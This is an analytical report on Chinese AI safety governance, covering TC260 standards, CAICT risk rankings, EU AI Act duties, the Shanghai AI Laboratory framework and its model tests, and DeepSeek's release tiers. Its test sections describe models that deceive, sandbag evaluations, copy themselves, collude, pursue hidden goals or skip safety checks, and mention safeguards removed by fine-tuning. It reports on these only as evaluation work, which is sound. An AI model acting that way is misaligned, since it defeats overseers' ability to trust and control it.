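China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 and added Article 20, under which the state will support AI research, improve ethics rules and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. The article is in a chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity. Concordia AI concluded in *AI Safety in China* that it creates no new obligations for developers, but it does give officials a basis for later rules.

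TC260's emergency-response guidelines of September 2025 are more practical. They divide AI incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grade them on four levels. Misinformation on a scale that threatens national security is an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of the second. Under the guidelines, companies should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their systems and report significant incidents to regulators. The guidelines briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks but don't cover other dangerous misuse or loss of control. Still, a company that followed them would have people on call and a way to reach the regulator, and it would also need these if one of its AI agents escaped its control.

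In March 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety (WG9) under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency centre, a research institute of the police ministry, a state information-security testing centre, and CAICT. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. But the six priorities TC260 published four days later were more ordinary: grading AI applications by risk, assessing how mature companies' safety work is, humanlike chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could reduce some frontier risks, though none of the six is explicitly about biological misuse or loss of control.

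By May, WG9 was discussing 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people from over 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). With so many participants, companies have plenty of chances to soften a text. Concordia AI, which describes the group as a sign that safety is becoming a higher priority, is itself a member.

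Chinese regulators can evidently write binding AI rules quickly when they want to. In April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies finished a regulation on AI companions about four months after publishing the draft, and it took effect in July. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14.

The other rule is more relevant to frontier development. The industry ministry and nine other institutions now require universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Certain high-risk projects also need an expert review. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final text dropped. Of the rules covered here, only this one could stop a dangerous project before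 anyone builds a product. Its practical effect depends on supporting standards that CAICT and another institute have said they will write. An institution can also send its reviews to an outside service centre, which may be more independent than its own committee or may just approve projects faster.

| Document | Date | Treatment of frontier risks | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | None | Yes: providers of public services in China |
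| TC260 frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Loss of control in every version, as a current problem in 3.0 | No |
| Emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | Risk monitoring in general terms | No new duties for developers |
| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Extra expert review for certain high-risk projects | Yes: universities, institutes and companies |
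| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk | Official guidance to developers, short of a regulation |

Under the May guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and the user should have the final decision. The guidelines are much more specific than the Cybersecurity Law, but a developer could read "improper behaviour" as anything from a wrong payment to an escape from a test environment.

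### How high these risks rank

CAICT's November 2025 report is the best evidence that frontier risk is not a strong official focus. It ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. It rated loss of control over very advanced AI a "medium-low priority", with very high severity but low near-term likelihood. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are less severe but already happen, were a medium priority. According to AI Safety in China, the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had warned of it that July. CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

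A planner with limited staff has reason to rank harms that are already occurring first, and CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for the rest. But if an unlikely catastrophe always ranks below common, minor harms, nobody prepares for it until it has visibly become more likely, and by then there may be little time.

CAICT's testing in 2025 fits the same pattern. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in the newsletter ChinAI, noted that CAICT's first safety benchmark in April 2024 had included a model's "appeal for power", but the early 2025 update covered only hallucination (made-up facts). A new version in February 2026 brought back deception and loss of control, but the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of its categories. In July, another centre under the industry ministry began building its own benchmark. *China works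 on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions, which begin with content safety and value alignment and do not include dangerous capabilities. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the content standard.

In September 2026, shortly before version 3.0 of the framework appeared, the CAC warned about loss of control and biological risks. Concordia AI reported the warning in *AI Safety in China* on 10 September. President Xi had already spoken of "loss of control" (失控) at the World AI Conference in July. Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* considers his use of the phrase more notable than the usual calls for "controllable" AI, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

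Some of the official alarm was about foreign models. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up swiftly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Fear of American hacking tools gives a government somewhat stronger reason to build defences than to slow down its own laboratories.

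The September warnings probably differ from CAICT's ranking because they came ten months later and from different bodies. CAICT answers to the industry ministry, which wants Chinese AI to grow, while the CAC's job is control. CAICT's ranking also depended on a low estimate of likelihood, which the incidents in the framework's box give reason to revise. The warnings came shortly before Chinese and American leaders were due to hold talks that would cover AI, but that timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic motive, at least for the framework, because TC260 had also published the two earlier versions in September. Officials probably do worry more about loss of control than they did in 2025, though they do not yet require developers to test for it before registering a chatbot.

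### European duties for the same models

Outside China, the European Union's AI Act already imposes a legal duty to deal with frontier risk. The Act applies to a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The duties for such models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

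Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and give the companies that build on their models the information they need. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For models with systemic risk, the Act also requires providers to notify the Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

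The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For a language model, a common estimate of that number is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters active for each token (a piece of text) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of its R1 model, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A capable Chinese model can therefore fall below the threshold because its training was efficient. The Commission may still designate such a model as a systemic risk, and developers have since trained larger models.

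The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 covers almost the same list, whereas METR's list of common thresholds leaves out manipulation, so DeepSeek's drafters had quite likely read the European text.

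A company that signs the Code promises to write a safety framework and to define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. Before release, it must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. It should normally also bring in independent evaluators. The Seoul signatories made similar promises, but the Code is backed by a law. Signing is voluntary, and no Chinese company was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. But a developer of a systemic-risk model that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A Chinese risk policy from late 2026 may therefore be a response to European law, which is unlikely to explain the Seoul pledge of May 2024.

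Under the EU AI Act, a developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to supply technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose developers have the same duties as OpenAI or Google. The Commission's guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the European market. A Chinese developer could therefore come under the Act by putting its weights on Hugging Face, even though the same upload requires no registration in China.

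Enforcement is harder for open weights because nobody can recall them, and the Code's measures against weight theft serve no purpose once the weights are public. Almost everything therefore depends on the assessment before release.

Developers can avoid obligations under the EU AI Act by keeping their models out of the European market. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the European Union, Britain and South Korea. If another company builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission's guidelines make that company responsible for the model. The Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no assets in Europe. So the Act puts much more pressure on Alibaba and ByteDance, which have large businesses there, than on a start-up that only offers its models for download.

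## The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework and its test results

The AIIA's commitments leave a company free to launch a model regardless of its safety test results. In July 2025, seven months after 17 companies signed them, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Under this framework, a developer whose model poses an unacceptable risk should suspend its development or release until the risk is lower. Concordia AI describes the framework as a guideline for companies that build general-purpose models, whereas the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic set out what those companies will do with their own models.

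The two organisations published version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. That November, Tse, Galeev and colleagues from Concordia AI and Zhipu adapted it to open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The laboratory has also tested existing models against its own limits, publishing a report in July 2025 and an update in February 2026.

### The AI-45° Law

The framework builds on an idea that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented at the World AI Conference in 2024 and later named the "AI-45° Law", though it has no legal force. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, equal progress in both produces a 45-degree line. A flatter line means that a developer's models are gaining capability faster than safety, and that the developer should put more effort into safety.

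The 45-degree line doesn't work well as a measurement, because capability and safety have no common unit. Suppose a new model gains 20 points on a programming test and 20 points on a test of refusing dangerous requests, both marked out of 100. Plotting safety against capability gives a line that climbs at 45 degrees. If the testers had marked safety out of ten, the same gain would be two points and the angle would be less than six degrees. Equal progress is also not enough for a model that starts out unsafe, because its safety stays too low for its capability.

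Zhou added some detail in 2025 with a five-level scale of AI systems and matching safety standards. A system on the fourth level, "Architect", outperforms 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou argued that it should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep it safe. It is unclear how anyone would test for that. At the same conference, Huo Fupeng, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, praised the law as a leading Chinese example of frontier safety thinking. The law is easy for an economic planner to accept because it calls for more safety work without limiting capability. The yellow and red lines, another part of Zhou's 2024 proposal, set that limit.

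### From identifying risks to governing them

The framework has six stages. In the first, a developer identifies what could go wrong. The laboratory's project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, groups the dangers by their source:

- Misuse comes from outsiders who deliberately exploit a model.
- Loss of control comes from a model's own tendency to undermine human control, though this group also includes a gradual decline in oversight.
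- Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgements in critical infrastructure.
- Systemic risks arise when institutions can't keep up with the technology, even if no single model is dangerous.

"Systemic risk" is narrower here than in European law, where it covers all severe harm from the most capable models.

In the second stage, the developer sets red lines, which mark outcomes it must not allow, and yellow lines, which mark early warning signs of those outcomes. Version 2.0 has separate red lines for cyber offence, biological harm, chemical harm, large-scale persuasion and loss of control.

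The developer finds the scenarios behind these lines by considering three things together, which the laboratory calls E-T-C analysis. *Deployment environment* (E) is where people will use the model, and under what rules and oversight. *Threat source* (T) is who or what could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. *Enabling capability* (C) is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. Analysts look especially for a bottleneck, an ability whose presence or absence determines whether the harm can happen.

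A model's risk can therefore change while its abilities stay the same. A model that can write working attack code poses little danger on an isolated network where students practise computer security, but more as a public chatbot, where the threat source includes anyone with an account.

In the third stage, risk analysis, the developer works out whether the model has crossed a yellow line or is likely to. This work begins before development and continues through testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The results determine the model's zone in the fourth stage, and the zone determines what the developer should do. Tse and colleagues adapted these duties to open-weight models.

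| Zone | Risk | Duty under the general framework | Duty for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, if modified versions would also be acceptable |
| Yellow | Past an early warning, short of a red line | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged or restricted release, for instance to vetted researchers first |
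| Red | Past a red line | Suspension of development, deployment or both | Suspension of the release; if the weights are already public, platforms and other users have to respond |

The fifth stage is mitigation. For a model in the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on user identity checks, filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people use it. The developer then assesses the remaining risk and repeats the process until that risk is acceptable. In the sixth stage, governance, the company sets up risk committees, review boards and clear lines of responsibility. All of these are internal, so a company that ignored its own committee would not be breaking a promise to anyone outside.

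### A worked example: help with laboratory protocols

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A student describes an experiment that keeps failing, and the model identifies a step that was too short. This is useful, and most people who ask such questions have ordinary reasons.

In the threat scenario, someone with some training in biology tries to produce a dangerous pathogen and keeps failing. Written instructions are often easier to find than an experienced colleague who can spot the mistake, so troubleshooting is a plausible bottleneck, and a model that does it well could substitute for the colleague. In E-T-C terms, the environment is a public chatbot without identity checks, the threat source is a malicious person with moderate skills, and the enabling capability is troubleshooting.

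The red line might then be that the model gives such a person the help they need to make a weapon capable of mass casualties. The developer can't wait for that to happen or safely stage it, and so needs an earlier sign. The yellow line might be that the model finds errors in realistic protocols about as reliably as an experienced laboratory worker. Testers can check this by planting mistakes in harmless protocols.

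If the model misses most of the mistakes, it stays in the green zone. If it finds them as well as the experts do, it enters the yellow zone. The company might then offer detailed laboratory help only to verified research institutions and block dangerous topics for everyone else. Next, the company tests the whole service again with people who try to get around the filters. If they can still get the critical help, the model enters the red zone and the company should suspend it.

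The E-T-C method requires the company to describe a whole chain of events instead of reporting a score on a biology exam. But it doesn't settle the hardest judgement, which is how much help is too much. That depends on what the person could have done without the model, and experts disagree about what that is.

### Eighteen models and eleven tests

The laboratory's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers 18 models available before 10 July 2025. Eight are Chinese: DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and six from Alibaba (three sizes of Qwen 2.5, two of Qwen 3, and the reasoning model QwQ). The others are four Llama models from Meta, Mistral Small 3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. Thirteen of the 18 are open-weight. The laboratory chose old and new versions, small and large models,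 and models with and without extended reasoning, to see how risk changes with each.

The selection left out stronger models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had on the market at the time (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4). The claim that "all recent frontier AI models" stayed out of the red zone is therefore broader than the tests support. Of the eight main Chinese developers, only Alibaba and DeepSeek were included, and the laboratory left out its own Intern models.

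Many of the 18 models were also too weak for their results to be very informative. The laboratory first measured their general ability, partly with GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require several steps and tools. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60.0% and DeepSeek-R1 50.3%, but nine of the 18 scored below 20%. The laboratory may have found "most" models safe in some areas partly because half of them could hardly complete any long task.

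The report describes eleven experiments in seven areas. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026, version 1.5), covers five of those areas.

| Area | What the experiments measure | Zone in July 2025 | Version 1.5, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden text; going from a vulnerability to a working attack | No model past the yellow line | More complex scenarios |
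| Biological and chemical risks | Troubleshooting of protocols; hazardous knowledge and refusal to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most models | Not among the five areas |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Yellow for most models | Persuasion between models, with newer models |
| Strategic deception | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberate underperformance in tests | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Updated |
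| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Secret pursuit of a different goal from the one developers set | No model past the yellow line | Agents that go wrong as they add to their memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Setting up a complete working copy on another machine without supervision | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Updated |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to defraud people | None assigned | Not among the five areas |

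To set the lines, the laboratory began with an outcome it considered intolerable, used the E-T-C analysis to find combinations of circumstances that could lead to it, and made those scenarios the yellow lines. It calls these limits "preliminary". They depend on expert judgement about which scenarios matter, so another group using the same method could put the lines elsewhere.

### How much the zones mean

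The green result for cyber offence is easier to interpret than most because it depends on pass-or-fail tests of whether a model can find hidden text on a server or produce a working attack. But it is weak evidence about later models. The July 2025 report warned that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models, which meant their developers were moving in the wrong direction by the laboratory's own 45-degree principle.

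The yellow rating for persuasion is less alarming than it looks, because the laboratory counts any significant change of opinion as successful persuasion and manipulation. A model that convinces someone to get vaccinated can change their opinion as much as one that talks them into a fraudulent investment. The laboratory's definition emphasizes hidden or unfair influence, but a change of opinion doesn't show whether the model used such influence. If ordinary persuasiveness is enough for a yellow rating, developers will probably stop treating the rating as a warning.

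In its biological and chemical tests, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling and a more thorough assessment to say more. This was a careful way to report uncertain evidence. But version 1.5 concentrates on other areas, which is a serious omission because biological misuse is among the most dangerous risks on the list.

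Two of the three biological and chemical experiments also measure a mixture of what a model knows and whether it refuses to answer. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose developer controls it, but refusals are much less reassuring in an open-weight model, because users can remove them with further training without removing the knowledge.

Both loss-of-control results that reached yellow involved reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Extended reasoning was also associated with large gains in ability. On a 2024 mathematics competition, Alibaba's QwQ solved 70.0% of the problems, while the company's standard model of the same size solved 23.3%. The training that made models useful for long tasks may also have made them better at copying themselves or more inclined to deceive. The comparison cannot prove this because the models also differ in other ways.

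Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, makes all the other results harder to interpret, because a model that hides its abilities in a cyber test would be rated green. If sandbagging contributed to some reasoning models' yellow ratings for deception, their green ratings for cyber offence deserve less trust. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

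In the July 2025 experiment, the area called uncontrolled AI research and development covered models that appear to follow their developers' goal during training while secretly pursuing another. Western companies usually use similar terms for models that can automate AI research, but a green result here does not mean that the models were poor AI researchers. Version 1.5 instead covers "mis-evolution", in which an agent that saves notes and writes its own tools can change its behaviour without any new training. For instance, it might record that tasks go faster when it skips a safety check, and then skip the check every time. The two editions measure different risks, so readers cannot treat their results as a trend.

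The laboratory assigned no zone for collusion because it regards collusion as a systemic risk that nobody can judge from a model's abilities alone. Of the seven areas, only collusion and the combined area of biology and chemistry lack a definite zone. None of the experiments covers accidents, the remaining group in the framework's list of dangers.

Version 1.5 also proposes and tests ways to reduce the risks, which makes it more useful to developers than ratings alone. The laboratory has also put DeepSight, a set of testing and diagnostic tools, on GitHub. DeepSight's evaluation part draws on more than 25 datasets, including those behind the framework's tests, so other groups can run much of the evaluation themselves. They will need to do this because the ratings quickly go out of date. In August 2026, for example, Concordia AI reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on its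 own monitoring platform.

### The problem with open weights

Version 2.0's yellow-zone measures all depend on the developer controlling users' access to the model. Chinese developers often give up that control by releasing the weights, so the framework was a poor fit for much of the country's AI industry.

In the laboratory's own tests, most of the 18 models (at least ten) were in the yellow zone for persuasion, which calls for controlled deployment. Only five of the 18 were closed, so at least five of the models in the yellow zone had open weights. The developers of those models could not have complied because the weights were already public.

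Tse and colleagues try to fix this by moving the limits. They argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do. In arithmetic terms, let *a* be the model's score on a test of dangerous capability at release, *g* the amount an attacker can add to that score by further training, and *t* the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable. A closed model exceeds the limit when *a* is greater than *t*, and an open-weight model does so when *a* + *g* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 70 and *g* is 15, an open-weight model exceeds the limit at any score above 55.

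In practice *g* is hard to estimate, and it grows with the attacker's resources. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources close to the original developer's. The analysis should cover more than ordinary users, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the modified model for everyone else. They therefore recommend that, before release, developers retrain their own models for harmful purposes and measure what the models can then do.

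Safeguards added after training are mostly weak against such attacks. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more durable, since an attacker cannot reactivate what the model never learned. But the attacker can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

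The companion leaves out loss of control when it lists how open release increases risk. Tse and colleagues explain that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is not very convincing, because open release can make a behaviour harder to stop even if it doesn't make it more likely. If a company discovers that a closed model tends to copy itself or resist shutdown, it can withdraw the model, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people.

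Another weak point is the use of *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Releases that go beyond the best closed models should get the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while models well below that level need only lighter checks. This is reasonable for a single release and avoids burdening small developers. But Chinese open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so most would escape the strictest requirements. Each release also raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues recognize that small increases can add up and recommend reviewing the threshold periodically, but they don't specify how much accumulated risk would be too much.

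### Can anyone measure a red line?

The companion adds a fourth dimension to the E-T-C analysis, *societal resilience* (R), meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In the laboratory example, R would be higher if companies that synthesize DNA checked every order for dangerous sequences. A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb.

The four terms in this apparent inequality have no units. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four and reject a separate test for each. This is reasonable, since a high score in one dimension may not matter if the others are low. But it means two honest teams can place the same model in different zones, and a company that wants to launch can choose the more optimistic estimate of resilience.

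Resilience also differs between countries, but anyone in the world can download an open-weight model. A model may be acceptable for a country with good cyber defences and unacceptable for one whose hospitals run on outdated software. A limit based on the most vulnerable country would greatly restrict what developers could release, while one based on the developer's home country would expose people elsewhere to risks that nobody had assessed for them.

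Parts of the framework are measurable. An outsider can check whether a model completed a given cyberattack or set up a working copy of itself. Those results can show that the model has reached a yellow line, provided the developer set the test and the pass mark beforehand. Red lines are harder to test because most concern real-world harm, and testers can only measure abilities that might lead to it.

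### How it compares with Western frameworks

Western companies began publishing frameworks for extreme risks in late 2023. The first were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American developers. These documents have to prepare companies for abilities that no model has yet shown. The Shanghai framework takes much the same approach. It specifies a danger in advance, calls for tests for early signs of it, and links the results to a decision about release. Elmgren and colleagues judged that the laboratory's tests built on global best practices.

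The order of the stages comes more from conventional risk management. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that AI developers have neglected methods that other industries refined over decades. Its framework has four parts: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. The Shanghai version gives thresholds their own stage and separates analysis from evaluation. A bank or chemical company would recognise most of these stages, which may make the framework easier for an existing risk department to use.

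The Shanghai framework covered a fairly wide range of risks for mid-2025. Several Western companies added sections on manipulation, misalignment or self-replication to their frameworks that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The same report finds that companies differ in how much room they leave between a test result and the actual limit, and in whether their strictest response is to pause development or to delete the weights. The Shanghai framework includes a warning zone and a suspension, but its wording lets a developer stop deployment while continuing development, which would not address a model that was already dangerous inside the company.

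The main difference is that Anthropic made its own promise, so critics can quote its policy against it if the company breaks it. DeepSeek made no such promise, so it would not be breaking one if it released a model that the Shanghai framework would put in the red zone.

The laboratory gives the usual public reasons for publishing, calling AI safety a "global public good" and urging collective action. It also describes its own approach as "industry-leading". It is unlikely to have published to comply with regulation, since no Chinese rule in July 2025 required tests for self-replication or deception, and the seven areas barely overlap with the content rules for chatbots. The tests took staff time and computing power, but the laboratory had no commercial launch to delay, so they are better evidence of its researchers' interest in extreme risks than of any willingness to give up revenue. The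 laboratory probably published partly to raise its standing abroad, though a document written only for foreign readers would hardly have needed a second version and updated test results.

### Whether developers follow it

The framework's red lines do not bind any company. In November 2025, four months after the framework was published, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared developers' risk policies and listed a framework for each of five Western developers but none for DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba. A Tsinghua University page on the first test report describes it as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but does not name them.

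Zhipu has come closest to adopting the framework. Three of its staff are among the eight contributors to the companion, which uses the red and yellow lines from version 2.0. Zhipu would find it awkward to ignore a text it helped to write. But the companion makes recommendations to developers in general, and contributing to it does not commit Zhipu to any decision about its next model.

Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 came a month after version 2.0 and closely resembles the treatment for a yellow-zone model. Tse and colleagues cite it as an example of staged release, but they don't assign the model a zone or attribute the decision to the framework. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) called it the first case, to their knowledge, of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as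 a reason to delay releasing a model's weights. The researcher took this as a sign of more sophisticated risk management in China, but did not credit the framework either. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and later worked with Zhipu on the companion, so it had good reason to mention any direct influence it knew of.

The framework could still gain force through official standards, since Zhou chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on international recognition of evaluation results, according to AI Safety in China. If the group turned any of the laboratory's tests into a national standard, it would have to replace "holistic judgment" with a pass mark.

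## Risk policies, safety teams and release decisions inside companies

No Chinese standard sets a threshold for acceptable frontier risk, so each developer decides for itself when a model is too dangerous to release. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal policy for making that decision. The policy draws partly on the Shanghai framework, since the summary refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

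### How DeepSeek sorts its models

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control, which includes models that copy or improve themselves. Cheng (2026) explains in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that, for each risk, DeepSeek's testers establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

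DeepSeek offers its models through its website and API, and also as downloadable weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Approval for one channel does not cover the other. The filters on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights, so the company has to test every model without the filters before releasing its weights.

This is probably the most useful rule in the policy, because it makes DeepSeek test what a downloader receives. The test can still understate the danger, so Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also retrain their models for harmful purposes, as a capable attacker would.

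DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed ones. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it does this separately for each risk because a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still lead in one dangerous area. Let *s* be the model's level in one risk area, *o* the level of the strongest open-weight model and *f* the level of the leading closed models.

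| Tier | Condition | What DeepSeek must do before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | *s* is below *o* | Ordinary safety assessment, including tests without guardrails |
| L2 | *s* is at least *o* but below *f* | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | *s* is at least *f* | Approval by the committee, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; otherwise no release of the weights |

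A red-line analysis estimates the safety margin, which is the distance between the remaining risk and a limit that DeepSeek must not cross. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and has not committed to publishing the full analysis behind a margin. A team under pressure to launch could therefore call a very small margin sufficient, and outsiders would have trouble showing that the team was wrong.

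### An invented model in the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a model called Heron. On a test of cyberattack skills marked out of 100, Heron scores 72, between the best open-weight model at 60 and the best closed model at 85, which puts it in L2 for cyberattacks. It scores below the best open-weight model on chemical and biological risks and on loss of control, so it is in L1 for both. On manipulating people, it scores 66, one point more than the best closed model, so it is in L3.

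A single L3 result triggers the strictest rule. DeepSeek could still offer Heron on its website, where filters can catch some attempts at manipulation and the company can close accounts. To release the weights, it would have to show that Heron does not cross the red line even without filters.

Phoenix Technology reports that if the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Suppose it retrains Heron and the manipulation score falls to 58, still above the best open-weight model's 55. Heron would then be in L2 for both cyberattacks and manipulation. DeepSeek would have to do a red-line analysis and add safeguards, preferably ones that keep working after release, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It should also consider releasing the weights in stages.

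Heron's testers have to be independent of the people who manage its release. Their estimate of each risk should cover its severity, its likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, how much danger Heron adds to what already exists, and how much it adds to a growing total. If the committee approves the release, Heron's model card (the technical description that comes with a model) has to confirm that the assessment took place, list the risks covered, summarise the results and explain the decision. Outsiders can check whether DeepSeek has kept this promise as soon as it releases its next model.

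DeepSeek can do much less after the release. According to Cheng, it will watch for public reports of problems and take complaints. Its licence and terms of use are also supposed to cover the harms in the policy. But the MIT licence does not restrict harmful use, so DeepSeek would have to add separate terms, which criminals would ignore.

### Limits that move with the competition

Suppose the committee rejects the retrained Heron because of its cyberattack skills. Three months later, a rival releases an open-weight model that scores 75. Heron's 72 now puts it in L1 for cyberattacks, where it needs no red-line analysis, although Heron hasn't changed. The rival may have no safety policy. If several developers adopted DeepSeek's rule, the least careful company in the market would loosen it for all of them.

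The same thing can happen at the upper limit. If the best closed model improves from 85 to 95, a DeepSeek model that scores 90 drops from L3 to L2. Because AI is advancing quickly, an ability that puts a model in L3 today could put it in L1 after a few generations.

DeepSeek's approach has a reasonable defence. If attackers can already download a stronger model, withholding Heron prevents little harm. Relative tiers also remain useful when models score too high for a test to distinguish them, and they direct attention to any model that becomes the strongest. DeepSeek's flagship models are often among the strongest open-weight ones, so many will probably fall into L2 and receive a proper review.

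Heron could still add to the danger if it were cheaper to run than the rival's model or worked on ordinary hardware, and comparing capabilities would not reveal this. The red lines are supposed to stay fixed, and DeepSeek says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But an L1 model gets no red-line analysis, so DeepSeek could release a model past a red line because a competitor had crossed it first. DeepSeek could largely solve this by setting a fixed score for each risk and doing the analysis for every model that exceeds it.

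### A committee made up of employees

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the members come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary.

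A committee of the minimum size could have one member from each of the seven teams. In a simple majority vote, the members from management, model development, product and operations could approve a release over the objections of security, legal and policy. The success of those first four teams depends more directly on launches. DeepSeek pays all seven members, and outside experts attend only by invitation, so the company could leave them out of a difficult case.

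DeepSeek may have created the committee at least partly to comply with regulations. China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science already set a minimum of seven members, and the measures of April 2026 require AI companies to have ethics committees. The 2023 rules also call for members from outside the institution, which is stricter than inviting experts when needed.

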